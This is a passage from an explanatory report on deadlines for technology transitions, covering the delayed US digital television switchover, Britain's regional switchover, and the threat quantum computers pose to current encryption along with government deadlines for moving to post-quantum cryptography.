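Nielsen measured how many households were "completely unready", meaning no television in the home could receive digital broadcasts. *The Digital Television Switch* (Erichson, 2009) gives Nielsen's figures for January 2008 and for the days around and after the switch-off. Of the remaining figures, the last comes from NTIA and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

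| Date | Completely unready households |
|---|---|
| January 2008 | 10.5% |
| December 2008 | 6.8% |
| 1 February 2009 | 5.1% |
| 15 February 2009 | 4.4% |
| 12 April 2009 | 3.2% |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5% |
| 12 June 2009 (switch-off) | 2.2% |
| Mid-July 2009 | 1.3% |
| October 2009 | 0.5% |

In the week around the June switch-off, the FCC's helpline received over 900,000 calls. About a quarter of the callers on 14 June could not receive a particular station. Some stations had moved to a different frequency band, so viewers had to scan for channels again or buy another aerial. Viewing fell but soon began to recover.

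### What the delay cost

Stations that kept their analogue transmitters running had to pay for electricity and maintenance, which some broadcasters put at around $10,000 a month, according to TV Technology's *DTV Delay Promises Torment for Broadcasters*. For the 971 stations that continued until June, four months at that rate would cost about $39 million. Other estimates were higher. The head of the public broadcaster PBS expected public stations alone to pay $22 million, partly because many had transmitter leases about to end, Today reported. One Republican estimated that energy could cost $140 million nationwide, according to Next TV.

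These figures leave out much of the disruption. Stations had booked crews, sometimes years ahead, to move aerials on their towers, and some could not move their digital signal to its permanent channel until an analogue station left. The mobile technology company Qualcomm, which planned to use the freed spectrum for mobile television, faced millions of dollars in extra costs and lost revenue. Congress extended the licences for the recovered spectrum by 116 days, but the extension did not compensate companies for the delay.

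PBS NewsHour's *Hundreds of Stations Proceeding With Transition From Analog to Digital TV* (2009) reports that 491 of the country's 1,796 full-power stations applied to switch on the original date of 17 February. On that day 417 stations switched, and 220 had already done so. Where all the stations of the four main networks in a market wanted to switch early, the FCC required at least one to keep broadcasting local news and emergency information in analogue. The February switch was a larger rehearsal than the one in Wilmington, although most of the stations were in smaller markets.

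### Britain's switch by region

Britain announced in September 2005 that it would switch one television region at a time to digital between 2008 and 2012. This was mainly because engineers had to convert 1,154 transmitter sites, and there were not enough specialists or equipment to do them all at once. With a single date, everyone would have had to wait until the last site was ready in 2012.

The government did not pay for most of this work or manage it directly. Broadcasters had to follow the timetable as a condition of their licences or, in the BBC's case, under an agreement with the government. They set up a company, Digital UK, to coordinate the work and inform the public. Even with separate dates for each region, a late transmitter could delay its neighbours. Bad weather in 2007 used up some of the spare time in the schedule, and by early 2008 the transmitter serving three million households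 in north-west England had none left.

The first area to switch was Copeland in Cumbria, with about 25,000 households, in October and November 2007. Over 99 percent of them had converted at least one television before the analogue signal ended. By February 2010 four regions with 4.8 million homes had switched, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *How is digital switchover going?* (2010). The main problems were retuning and places where signals from two regions overlapped. Northern Ireland finished the process in October 2012, and the government published its announcement under the title *On time and under budget, an all-digital UK* (2012). Data from the regulator Ofcom suggest that few people lost out, since 98 percent of households had digital television at the end of that year.

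Britain's help scheme was for people who were aged 75 or over, were blind or partially sighted, or received certain disability benefits. A contractor supplied and installed an easy-to-use receiver and upgraded the aerial if necessary. This was free for people on low-income benefits and cost others £40. A 35-year-old on unemployment benefit with no disability got nothing, because the scheme was meant for people who would find the change physically difficult. American coupons helped anyone pay for a box, but people who could not connect it had to find help elsewhere.

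The government set aside £603 million for the scheme from the television licence fee, assuming that 65 percent of eligible people would use it, but far fewer did in Copeland. When the National Audit Office put Copeland's figures into the government's cost model, the estimated cost fell by about £250 million, though the office warned that Copeland might not be typical. The *Twenty-Eighth Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, recommended reviewing the scheme after the next region switched and changing it if necessary before going further.

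The calculation from Copeland proved accurate. In October 2010 a speaker in the House of Lords put take-up at 20 percent and the likely underspend at £250 million to £300 million, and complained that licence payers had paid too much (Parallel Parliament, 2010). Low take-up could also mean that the scheme was missing people who needed it. The BBC found that communication with eligible people had been the weakest part of the Copeland scheme, and thought the £40 charge might have put some off. By the end, the national scheme had helped more than 1.3 million people.

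Both governments misjudged demand. Britain had money left over, while the United States left people without coupons just before the deadline. Britain also ran the whole scheme in a small area first and had several years to apply what it learned. The United States had five months after Wilmington, and all its remaining markets had the same deadline.

A single date can work when few people depend on the old signal. The Netherlands ended analogue broadcasting in one night in December 2006, when most homes already had cable. Sweden and Finland had also finished by February 2008. Britain allowed more time than most countries because its transmitter network was complicated.

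### Whether the United States should have moved the date

Opponents of the delay said it would confuse people after a long campaign about 17 February. The delay also risked making people take the deadline less seriously. Nobody had expected the 1997 target to hold, and another change could suggest that it was better to wait. The delay was also unfair to stations that had prepared on time and now had to run two transmitters or get permission to end analogue broadcasts early.

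Nielsen's figures give some support to this view. The share of unready households fell by 0.7 percentage points in the first two weeks of February, when the original date was close. It then took eight weeks, from 12 April to 7 June, to fall by another 0.7 points, although NTIA had cleared the waiting list. The households that remained may have been harder to reach, but that can't be the whole explanation. The share fell by 0.9 points in the month after the switch-off, so losing the picture apparently prompted people to act faster than four more months of warnings had.

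Fix on failure works fairly well for a television, because the owner notices the fault immediately and can usually repair it with a cheap box. About 2.5 million households had no digital reception on the weekend after the switch-off, and a million of them had gained it by 12 July, according to TV Technology's *Border and LP Stations Take Up DTV Disruption Slack*. Some of the others could still watch low-power or foreign stations. In December 2008 Congress had also allowed some stations to broadcast emergency information in analogue for 30 days after the switch, which reduced the most serious danger, that people would miss emergency information.

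Even so, about five million households were completely unready in mid-February, twice as many as in June. Without the delay, perhaps 2.5 million more would have lost all television at once, many of them for weeks. Recovery would also have been harder than in June, because call centres were not ready and nearly two million households were waiting for coupons. Those households had followed the government's instructions, and keeping the deadline to protect its credibility would have punished them for a funding rule they could not control.

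The best alternative was to fix the coupon shortage in early January and keep the date. People eventually used almost 35 million coupons, worth about $1.4 billion, which was only slightly more than the original limit of $1.34 billion. This suggests the underlying shortage was small, though some people used coupons only because they had more time. But there was little time left to fix it. NTIA took 32 days to clear the waiting list after the stimulus law passed. If it had received money when Gutierrez asked for it on 14 January and worked at the same pace, it would have finished on 15 February, with the last coupons still in the post. The list was shorter in January, so NTIA might have finished sooner, but late applicants would still have risked getting their coupons too late.

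By February the delay was probably justified, but Congress could have made it unnecessary by changing the funding rule the previous autumn. The delay also damaged the deadline's credibility less than the 1997 exceptions had, because Congress chose a new date only four months away, did not make it depend on how many people were ready, and soon provided money for the main problem. When legislators postpone a duty, as the EU has done with parts of its AI law, it matters whether they say what has to be finished in the extra time and who will pay for it.

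## When a quantum computer might break today's encryption

Specialists can only estimate when quantum computers will become able to break today's encryption, a date known as Q-Day. Nobody controls that date, whereas Congress controlled the date of the digital television switchover and could give American households four more months to prepare.

### Public keys, signatures and Shor's algorithm

Two computers that already share a secret key can encrypt messages quickly and safely. Computers that don't share one must first agree on a key while others may be listening, and public-key encryption makes this possible. In RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has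 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the primes from it. Newer methods rely on a different hard problem involving points on an elliptic curve.

Digital signatures use the two keys the other way round. The owner signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A phone uses signatures to check that an update came from its maker, and a browser uses them to check that it has reached a bank's real website.

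Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 2. Divided by 15, they leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2², which is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and the method sometimes fails and has to start again with a different number in place of 2.

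For a 617-digit number, the pattern can take so many steps to repeat that no ordinary computer could find its length. A quantum computer can do the calculation on a combination of a huge number of powers at once. It cannot read out all the results, but a further operation makes most of the wrong answers cancel, so a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve methods.

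Encryption with a key that both sides already share is much safer. The best known quantum attack on AES-128, a common method of this kind, needs about 2⁶⁴ evaluations in sequence, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). At a million evaluations a second, that would take over 580,000 years. The weak points are therefore the key agreement at the start of a connection and the signatures that prove who the two sides are.

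No machine can run Shor's algorithm on real keys yet because qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, make too many errors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algorithm needs billions of operations without a mistake, while a machine without error correction can manage thousands. Engineers can correct errors by spreading the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. Breaking RSA takes between one thousand and a few thousand logical qubits, which by the usual estimate would need hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits.

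### Harvest now, decrypt later

A spy who cannot read an encrypted connection can still record it, including the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on a key. After Q-Day, a quantum computer could work out the key from that exchange and decrypt the rest. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, said in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose.

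Upgrading the encryption later does not protect copies that somebody has already made. Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, quotes the physicist Shohini Ghose as saying that Q-Day is "in a sense, in the past". This is true of information that may have to stay secret for decades, such as a patient's medical history or the name of a journalist's source, but not of most internet traffic, which nobody will want to read in ten years.

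Operators of the first code-breaking quantum computers would also have to choose their targets. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their proposed machine would take 3.14 days to break one RSA-2048 key and about an hour to break a common type of elliptic-curve key. Running all year, it could break about 116 RSA-2048 keys or 8,500 of the elliptic-curve keys. Browsers normally agree on a new key for each connection, so even 8,500 keys would decrypt only a tiny share of the recorded traffic. Governments and companies with valuable long-term secrets would be most at risk from early machines.

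### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian specialist in quantum computing and cryptography, proposed a test of whether an organisation is late in moving to post-quantum cryptography. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the move will take, and *z* the number of years until Q-Day. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of its data will be exposed.

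Suppose *x* is 10, *y* is 7 and *z* is 12. The organisation will use the old encryption until year 7, and the last data it sends that way must stay secret until year 17. A quantum computer could read that data from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years. Data sent between years 2 and 7 is at risk. Anything sent earlier is safe, because it will no longer need to be secret by year 12.

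With the same *x* and *y*, the decision depends heavily on *z*:

| Years until Q-Day (*z*) | Longest exposure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 years | Even an instant move would leave data sent today exposed for 5 years |
| 12 | 5 years | Avoiding all exposure means finishing in 2 years instead of 7 |
| 17 | none | The organisation must start now and finish on time |
| 25 | none | It can wait up to 8 years before starting |

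The earlier rule for the last safe start applies here with one change. The deadline for protecting secrets comes *x* years before Q-Day, so the last safe start is *z* − *x* − *y* years from now. In the example, that date was five years ago.

The inequality shows only whether data could be exposed. It leaves out the chance that somebody has copied the data and would spend time on a quantum computer to read it. It also treats *z* as a known number, but planners have only a forecast, so they have to estimate how likely Q-Day is within *x* + *y* years.

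### Why signatures are different

Attackers cannot harvest signatures in the same way. A quantum computer built in 2038 cannot change which update a phone accepted in 2026. A forger has to act while people still trust the old method, so *x* is zero and the organisation is late only if *y* is greater than *z*. With *y* at 7 and *z* at 12, it has five years to spare for its signatures, although it is already five years late in protecting its secrets.

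Long-lived products and documents are exceptions. A carmaker might install a chip today that can check only the old type of signature. If the car lasts 15 years and Q-Day comes in 12, a forger could send it false updates for its last three years. In this case, *x* is the product's lifetime. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. A signed contract or land record can also matter for decades, and someone could forge a backdated version after Q-Day, but its owner can have the original signed again with a new method before then.

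Missing the deadline for signatures could be worse than missing it for secrets. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, points out that attackers could impersonate a bank or a software maker, which would let them take over systems in use as well as read old messages. Bitcoin owners also authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Within hours of the NSA's warning, 200 bitcoin moved from four wallets unused since bitcoin's first year to newer types of address, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The owners may have moved them for reasons unrelated to the warning.

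### How large a machine it would take

In 2012, researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion qubits, Membrey writes. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits running for about eight hours, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). In May 2025, Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten, and Pappalardo and colleagues lowered it further in October.

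Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time gives a rough measure of the total work:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | about 8 hours | about 7 |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | about 3 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

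On these rounded figures, Gidney's 2025 design needs a twentieth of the qubits but may run for about twenty times as long. The design still brings Q-Day closer, because qubits are hard to build and a spy could accept waiting a week to break a key.

The two 2026 estimates also assume better hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) assumes a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, similar to a larger version of Google's existing processors. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, which a flat layout does not allow. It also uses error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively.

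Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", which rarely flip by accident between 0 and 1, so engineers can concentrate on correcting the other main type of error. They reach the figure of 22,593 by assuming that a qubit flips about once a century, which is far less often than anyone has measured so far. If it flipped about once an hour, the machine would need around 45,000 qubits. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, so they have an interest in showing how few would be enough.

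Researchers at Caltech have proposed an even smaller design, with as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms. But *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), a plan for a full-scale machine published in September, is based on about a million physical qubits. The qubit counts in these two designs from the same year differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because the designs use different hardware.

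Existing machines fall short of all of them. Membrey says the best ones with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits, so even the October design would need more than 20 times as many. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Cryptographically Relevant Quantum Computer (CRQC)*, the best machines have dozens of logical qubits, while the October design uses 1,433. Qubit counts probably understate the gap, since the qubits also have to work together through billions of operations.

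The public may get some warning before a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller demonstration, breaking an outdated 512-bit key, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already break such keys, but doing it with Shor's algorithm would test every part of the attack on RSA-2048. A company would want to announce that result, though an intelligence agency probably would not.

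### Expert forecasts and the case for doubt

The longest-running survey of expert opinion on when a quantum computer might break today's encryption is Mosca and Piani's, which is annual. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* has answers from 26 specialists. On average, they put the chance of such a computer within ten years at 28 to 49 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. Experts chose from ranges of probability, and the two figures are the averages of the low and high ends of those ranges. A year earlier, the averages were about 19 and 34 percent, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*.

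By these figures, an organisation whose *x* and *y* in Mosca's inequality add up to ten years has a 28 to 49 percent chance of exposure. For the example with 17 years, the chance would be 43 to 68 percent if Q-Day, having not already come, were equally likely to arrive in any given year. The actual chance is probably higher, because the experts in the 2024 survey thought Q-Day much more likely to arrive in the second five years than in the first.

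The survey has weaknesses. It sampled only twenty-six people, and specialists who build quantum computers may be too hopeful about them. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products. The latest report is dated 9 March 2026, so its experts had not seen the October estimate.

Sceptics think the falling estimates are little help in predicting when anyone will build the machine. All of them are calculations about hardware that does not exist, and a better algorithm does not make qubits more reliable. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) supports part of this view. At the error rates measured in superconducting qubits, the median number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 is about 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the plausible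 range spans a factor of about forty. These error rates are close to the level at which error correction stops working, so slightly worse qubits would require a much larger machine.

The mathematician Gil Kalai goes further and argues that noise will prevent large quantum computers from ever working. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, reply that nobody knows of a fundamental barrier. Kalai holds a minority view, but only a working large quantum computer could refute it completely.

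The more moderate doubts are a good reason to distrust any particular year for Q-Day, but a weaker reason for people with long-lived secrets to delay switching to post-quantum encryption. If a sceptic puts the chance of Q-Day at only 1 percent a year, the chance over 17 years is still about 16 percent, which a hospital or an intelligence agency might well find too high. Someone whose data loses its value in a year could reasonably wait longer to switch.

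### What AI has changed

There is little public evidence that AI has reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break today's encryption. PwC's *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) credits AI with helping to improve algorithms and error correction, but PwC sells companies advice on such risks. AI's clearest effect so far has been on the mathematics of encryption.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for attacking structured lattices, the mathematical basis of the main post-quantum standards. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) at first concluded that some of the new cryptographic methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". After the paper came out, Aaronson added that the computation required grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, so the effect on real systems might depend on whether anyone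 can reduce that growth. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the standards, which are already impractical. It would also take far more quantum resources than breaking today's encryption, so the group recommended continuing the move to the post-quantum standards.

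Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and that these do not affect the post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

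Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer quoted by Tsai, infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no great advance in quantum hardware. He thinks 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, the most common kind, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In its guidance, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which fits this reading. But it does not say that any method has been broken, and outsiders cannot check Valsorda's inference while the details remain secret.

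If Valsorda is right, forecasts of Q-Day leave out part of the risk, because for the owner of a secret, *z* is the time until anyone can break the encryption by any means. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a practical attack with ordinary computers within ten years, independent of progress in quantum computing. Combined with the survey's 28 to 49 percent for a quantum computer, that gives a 42 to 59 percent chance that the encryption is broken by one or the other. Nobody has published a real figure to replace the 20 percent. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it and other cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections because of what AI can now do.

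## Government deadlines for quantum-safe encryption, and progress so far

Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption without waiting for specialists to agree on when Q-Day will come. The United States first aimed for 2035, but in June 2026 it brought the deadlines for its most important systems forward to 2030 and 2031. No government could enforce such deadlines until cryptographers had agreed on a replacement.

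### Eight years to choose the replacements

Programmers knew from the start how to repair a two-digit year, but in 2016 cryptographers had no agreed substitute for RSA or elliptic curves. That year NIST invited them to submit methods that would resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 designs, and researchers spent years trying to break them. Some successful attacks came late. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a design still under consideration, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A government that had already adopted SIKE alone would have been less secure than with RSA.

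NIST released three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a web page from NCCoE, a NIST centre that helps organisations make the change. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on structured lattices, the mathematics that Anthropic's AI-found algorithm attacks. SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices, so it would remain secure if lattice methods were broken, but it is slower and its signatures are much larger.

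### How 2035 became 2030

President Biden set the 2035 goal in a memorandum in May 2022. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the White House budget office, OMB, to make agencies plan for the change. According to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a consultant's guide to the rules, agencies had to prepare but had no binding deadline for finishing.

In November 2024, NIST then published a draft schedule for retiring the old methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). The draft would have deprecated shorter keys such as RSA-2048 after 2030, meaning agencies could still use them at their own risk, and disallowed all quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title in October 2026. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key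 size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The final version also keeps the 2035 limit, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

The binding dates came from President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It covers "high value assets", which are information and systems that agencies have designated as especially important, and "high impact systems", where a security failure would do severe damage. National security systems have separate rules. The order contains these main requirements:

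- each agency must name a migration lead within 30 days, to oversee its inventory and plan;
- the covered systems must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030;
- they must use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031;
- officials must propose a rule within 180 days, by 19 December 2026, that would make certain federal contractors comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030;
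- NIST must complete a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027.

The contractor rule could affect many companies that never deal with the government, because a contractor that needs compliant products will demand them from its suppliers. The order sets no deadline for private owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, and offers them only help with planning.

Two days later, OMB's director set out a detailed timetable in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, memorandum M-26-15 (Vought, 2026). It gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan. They are to spend 2026 and 2027 mainly on inventories, run trials and early migrations in 2027 and 2028, and then convert their priority systems in time for the deadlines. They have until 2035 to convert the rest. The memorandum aims to reduce "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, five years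 earlier than the date in Biden's almost identically worded goal.

The deadlines do not depend on a forecast of Q-Day. The order contains no estimate, and Vought writes only that a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive "in the coming decade". According to the consultant's guide, officials based the dates on how hard the change is, existing rules and the risk that spies are already collecting data. An agency therefore cannot put off the work whenever a physicist publishes a later estimate. But meeting the deadline does not guarantee safety, because Q-Day could come in 2029.

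The deadlines are also tight. NIST itself wrote that they "leave little margin", as Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to NIST's final guidance, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. A change of that length that began in August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 deadline is near the early end of that range, and the priority systems have to change their key establishment in a little over six years.

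Vought told agencies to align their plans, due on 22 October, with NIST's transition report. NIST did not publish the final version until 27 October, so agencies that submitted on time had to work from the draft, which was more lenient.

### Why key establishment comes first

The order puts key establishment a year ahead of signatures mainly because of "harvest now, decrypt later", which threatens secrets but not most signatures. Key establishment is also easier to change, because TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, lets the two sides negotiate the method.

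The browser first sends two public values, one for an elliptic-curve method and one for ML-KEM. If the server supports both methods, it replies with values of its own. Each side then computes two shared secrets and combines them to produce the session key. A server that supports only the older elliptic-curve method can reply with that, and the connection works as before.

Engineers call this combination a hybrid. A spy has to break both methods to read the data, so a flaw in ML-KEM would leave the connection about as safe as one that uses only the older method. Vought allows hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and tells agencies to evaluate the extra complexity first.

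Signatures are harder because they depend on a chain of trust. A browser accepts a website's key because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, has signed a certificate for it. The authority's signing key usually has its own certificate, signed with another key, and the browser has a built-in list of the keys at the top of the chain. Authorities, websites and browsers all have to support the new signatures before a website can rely on them alone.

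Adding new signatures does not stop forgery while browsers still accept the old kind, because a forger with a quantum computer can present an old-style certificate. Post-quantum key establishment makes a connection safer from the day it is switched on, but new signatures bring their full benefit only when people stop accepting the old ones. Under the June 2026 strategy of the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, a system counts as finished only after the old methods have been removed.

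### Dates set by other bodies

The NSA, which sets the rules for national security systems, has a purchasing rule as well as deadlines. From 1 January 2027, new equipment and software for these systems must support its approved post-quantum methods unless the NSA grants an exception. The rule takes effect gradually, as owners replace old equipment. If a device lasts six years, one bought just before the rule starts will be due for replacement by the end of 2032. Networking equipment and software signing must use only the new methods by 2030, and operating systems, cloud services and specialised devices must do so by 2033.

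EU governments published a joint roadmap in June 2025. It recommends that every member state start the transition by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and convert as many medium-risk uses as feasible by the end of 2035. These dates are not directly binding. Australia plans to complete its whole transition by 2030, according to *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA. Google, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare chose 2029 as the target for their own systems.

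| Deadline | Set by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems |
| 2029 | Google, Microsoft | Their own systems |
| End of 2030 | US executive order | Key establishment in priority federal systems |
| End of 2030 | EU roadmap | High-risk uses |
| 2030 | Australia | Complete transition |
| End of 2031 | US executive order | Signatures in priority federal systems |
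| 2033 | NSA | Last categories of national security systems |
| 2035 | OMB and NIST | Remaining federal systems; old methods disallowed |

These dates have tended to move earlier, unlike the American deadline for digital television. Ivezic (2026) follows such deadlines in 24 jurisdictions and also finds, in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, that regulators keep bringing them forward. One reason is that estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break current encryption have fallen. Another may be that an early date is easy to announce while it is still years away. Congress postponed the television switchover six days before it was due, and the pressure to postpone the 2030 deadline will probably be strongest in 2029 and 2030, when agencies that are behind ask for more time.

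### How web traffic changed in under two years

Post-quantum key agreement has spread much faster than IPv6 did. IPv6 took about 14 years to go from 0.5 percent of users to half. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported that post-quantum key agreement protected nearly 2 percent of TLS 1.3 connections to its network in March 2024 and more than half of human-generated traffic by late October 2025. The two Cloudflare figures measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase.

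Both changes require support at each end of the connection. With encryption, though, a few companies control much of both ends and can add the new method through a software update. Google switched it on by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, before NIST had finished the standard, and Apple added it to its operating systems in September 2025. Cloudflare switched it on for the websites it serves, so their owners didn't have to do anything. The new method adds only about 2.3 kilobytes to the start of a connection, and nobody has to run a second network.

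As a result, many people have some protection against harvesting without having heard of it. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) advises ordinary users to keep their browser and the messaging app Signal up to date, because both already mostly protect against later decryption.

Cloudflare's figure is still a poor measure of the whole transition. It covers only the connection between the user and Cloudflare, and the data may continue to the website's own server under older encryption. It also leaves out most of the encryption used inside banks, hospitals and government departments. It measures only key agreement, so a connection can count as post-quantum while the website still proves its identity with an elliptic-curve signature.

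### Why certificates and devices lag

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found the same split in commercial products. Suppliers were already shipping post-quantum key exchange but were behind on signatures (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

The larger size of post-quantum signatures is part of the problem. According to Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, an RSA-3072 signature takes up 384 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 4,595 for the largest, which the NSA requires for most purposes. The signatures in a connection that checks three of them take up about 7.3 kilobytes with the smallest version, instead of 1.2 with RSA-3072. A laptop can handle this easily. Regenscheid expects more trouble where signals have little room for extra data, as with GPS satellites and the messages cars send to one another.

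Federal agencies also generally need encryption products that have passed official tests in NIST's validation programme, and the consultant's guide puts the wait at 18 months or longer. A supplier whose product takes 18 months would have to submit it by the middle of 2029 to have it approved by the end of 2030, and the agency would still need time to install it. The executive order told NIST to speed up the programme, but the wait for validation could still delay agencies and suppliers that have prepared for several years.

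Browser makers can force certificates to change sooner. A website loses many of its visitors if Chrome rejects its certificate, so Google has power over websites much as governments had power over broadcasters through licensing. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, an article in a security newsletter (BagheeraAltered, 2026), reports that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key used by certificate authorities on 15 March 2027, which leaves websites about three months. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. Chrome's change removes one type of key and does not by itself make every certificate quantum-safe, but it shows how quickly a company can act when it controls what users' software accepts.

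Nobody has that kind of control over a factory controller or a hospital scanner. The owner may have to wait for the manufacturer to write an update, and then check that the updated device still works with everything connected to it. If the device has too little memory for the new signatures, or the manufacturer no longer exists, the owner has to replace it. Vought told agencies to identify systems that cannot support the new methods and prioritize replacing or retiring them.

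### Finding the old encryption

Agencies have to find their vulnerable encryption before they can replace it, and auditors have found most of this preparation incomplete. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that none of the 24 major departments and agencies had fully addressed all three preparatory practices drawn from OMB's guidance. Agencies lacked people who understood cryptography, procedures for making inventories and estimating costs, and plans for testing. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two partly agreed, seven took no position, and one rejected three of its four recommendations.

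The report, published in October 2026, is the public version of a confidential one from September 2025, so it describes the agencies before the executive order. They may have improved since, but OMB had already been asking for inventories since November 2022. Federal agencies were also late with their Y2K inventories, but they had a deadline that nobody could move and quarterly progress reports. The 2022 law on quantum preparation requires annual reports to Congress until at least 2029, so the requirement could lapse the year before the first deadline.

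Finding encryption can be harder than finding two-digit years. An agency could search the programs it owned for dates, but much of its encryption is inside products it bought, whose source code it cannot read. Vought recommends combining several automatic methods. Some tools search program code for encryption functions, others check lists of a product's components, and network scanners detect which encryption methods computers actually use. The results go into a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the encryption in each piece of hardware or software.

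If suppliers provided such lists in a standard form, customers would not each have to investigate the same product. The executive order requires guidance on the lists' minimum contents by about 19 March 2027, so agencies that began their inventories on time will have done part of the work before they know what the standard list should contain.

There is less evidence about companies, and much of it comes from firms that sell help with the change. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a survey by Sectigo, which sells digital certificates and software for managing them. In the survey, 38 percent of organisations said they had fully assessed their exposure to quantum attacks. The 2025 figure was 14 percent, but that survey used a different sample, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress. Assessing exposure is also only the first step. Only 4 percent had fully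 automated the management of their certificates, which may be the more useful result, because the rest will have to replace at least some certificates by hand.

### Making the next change easier

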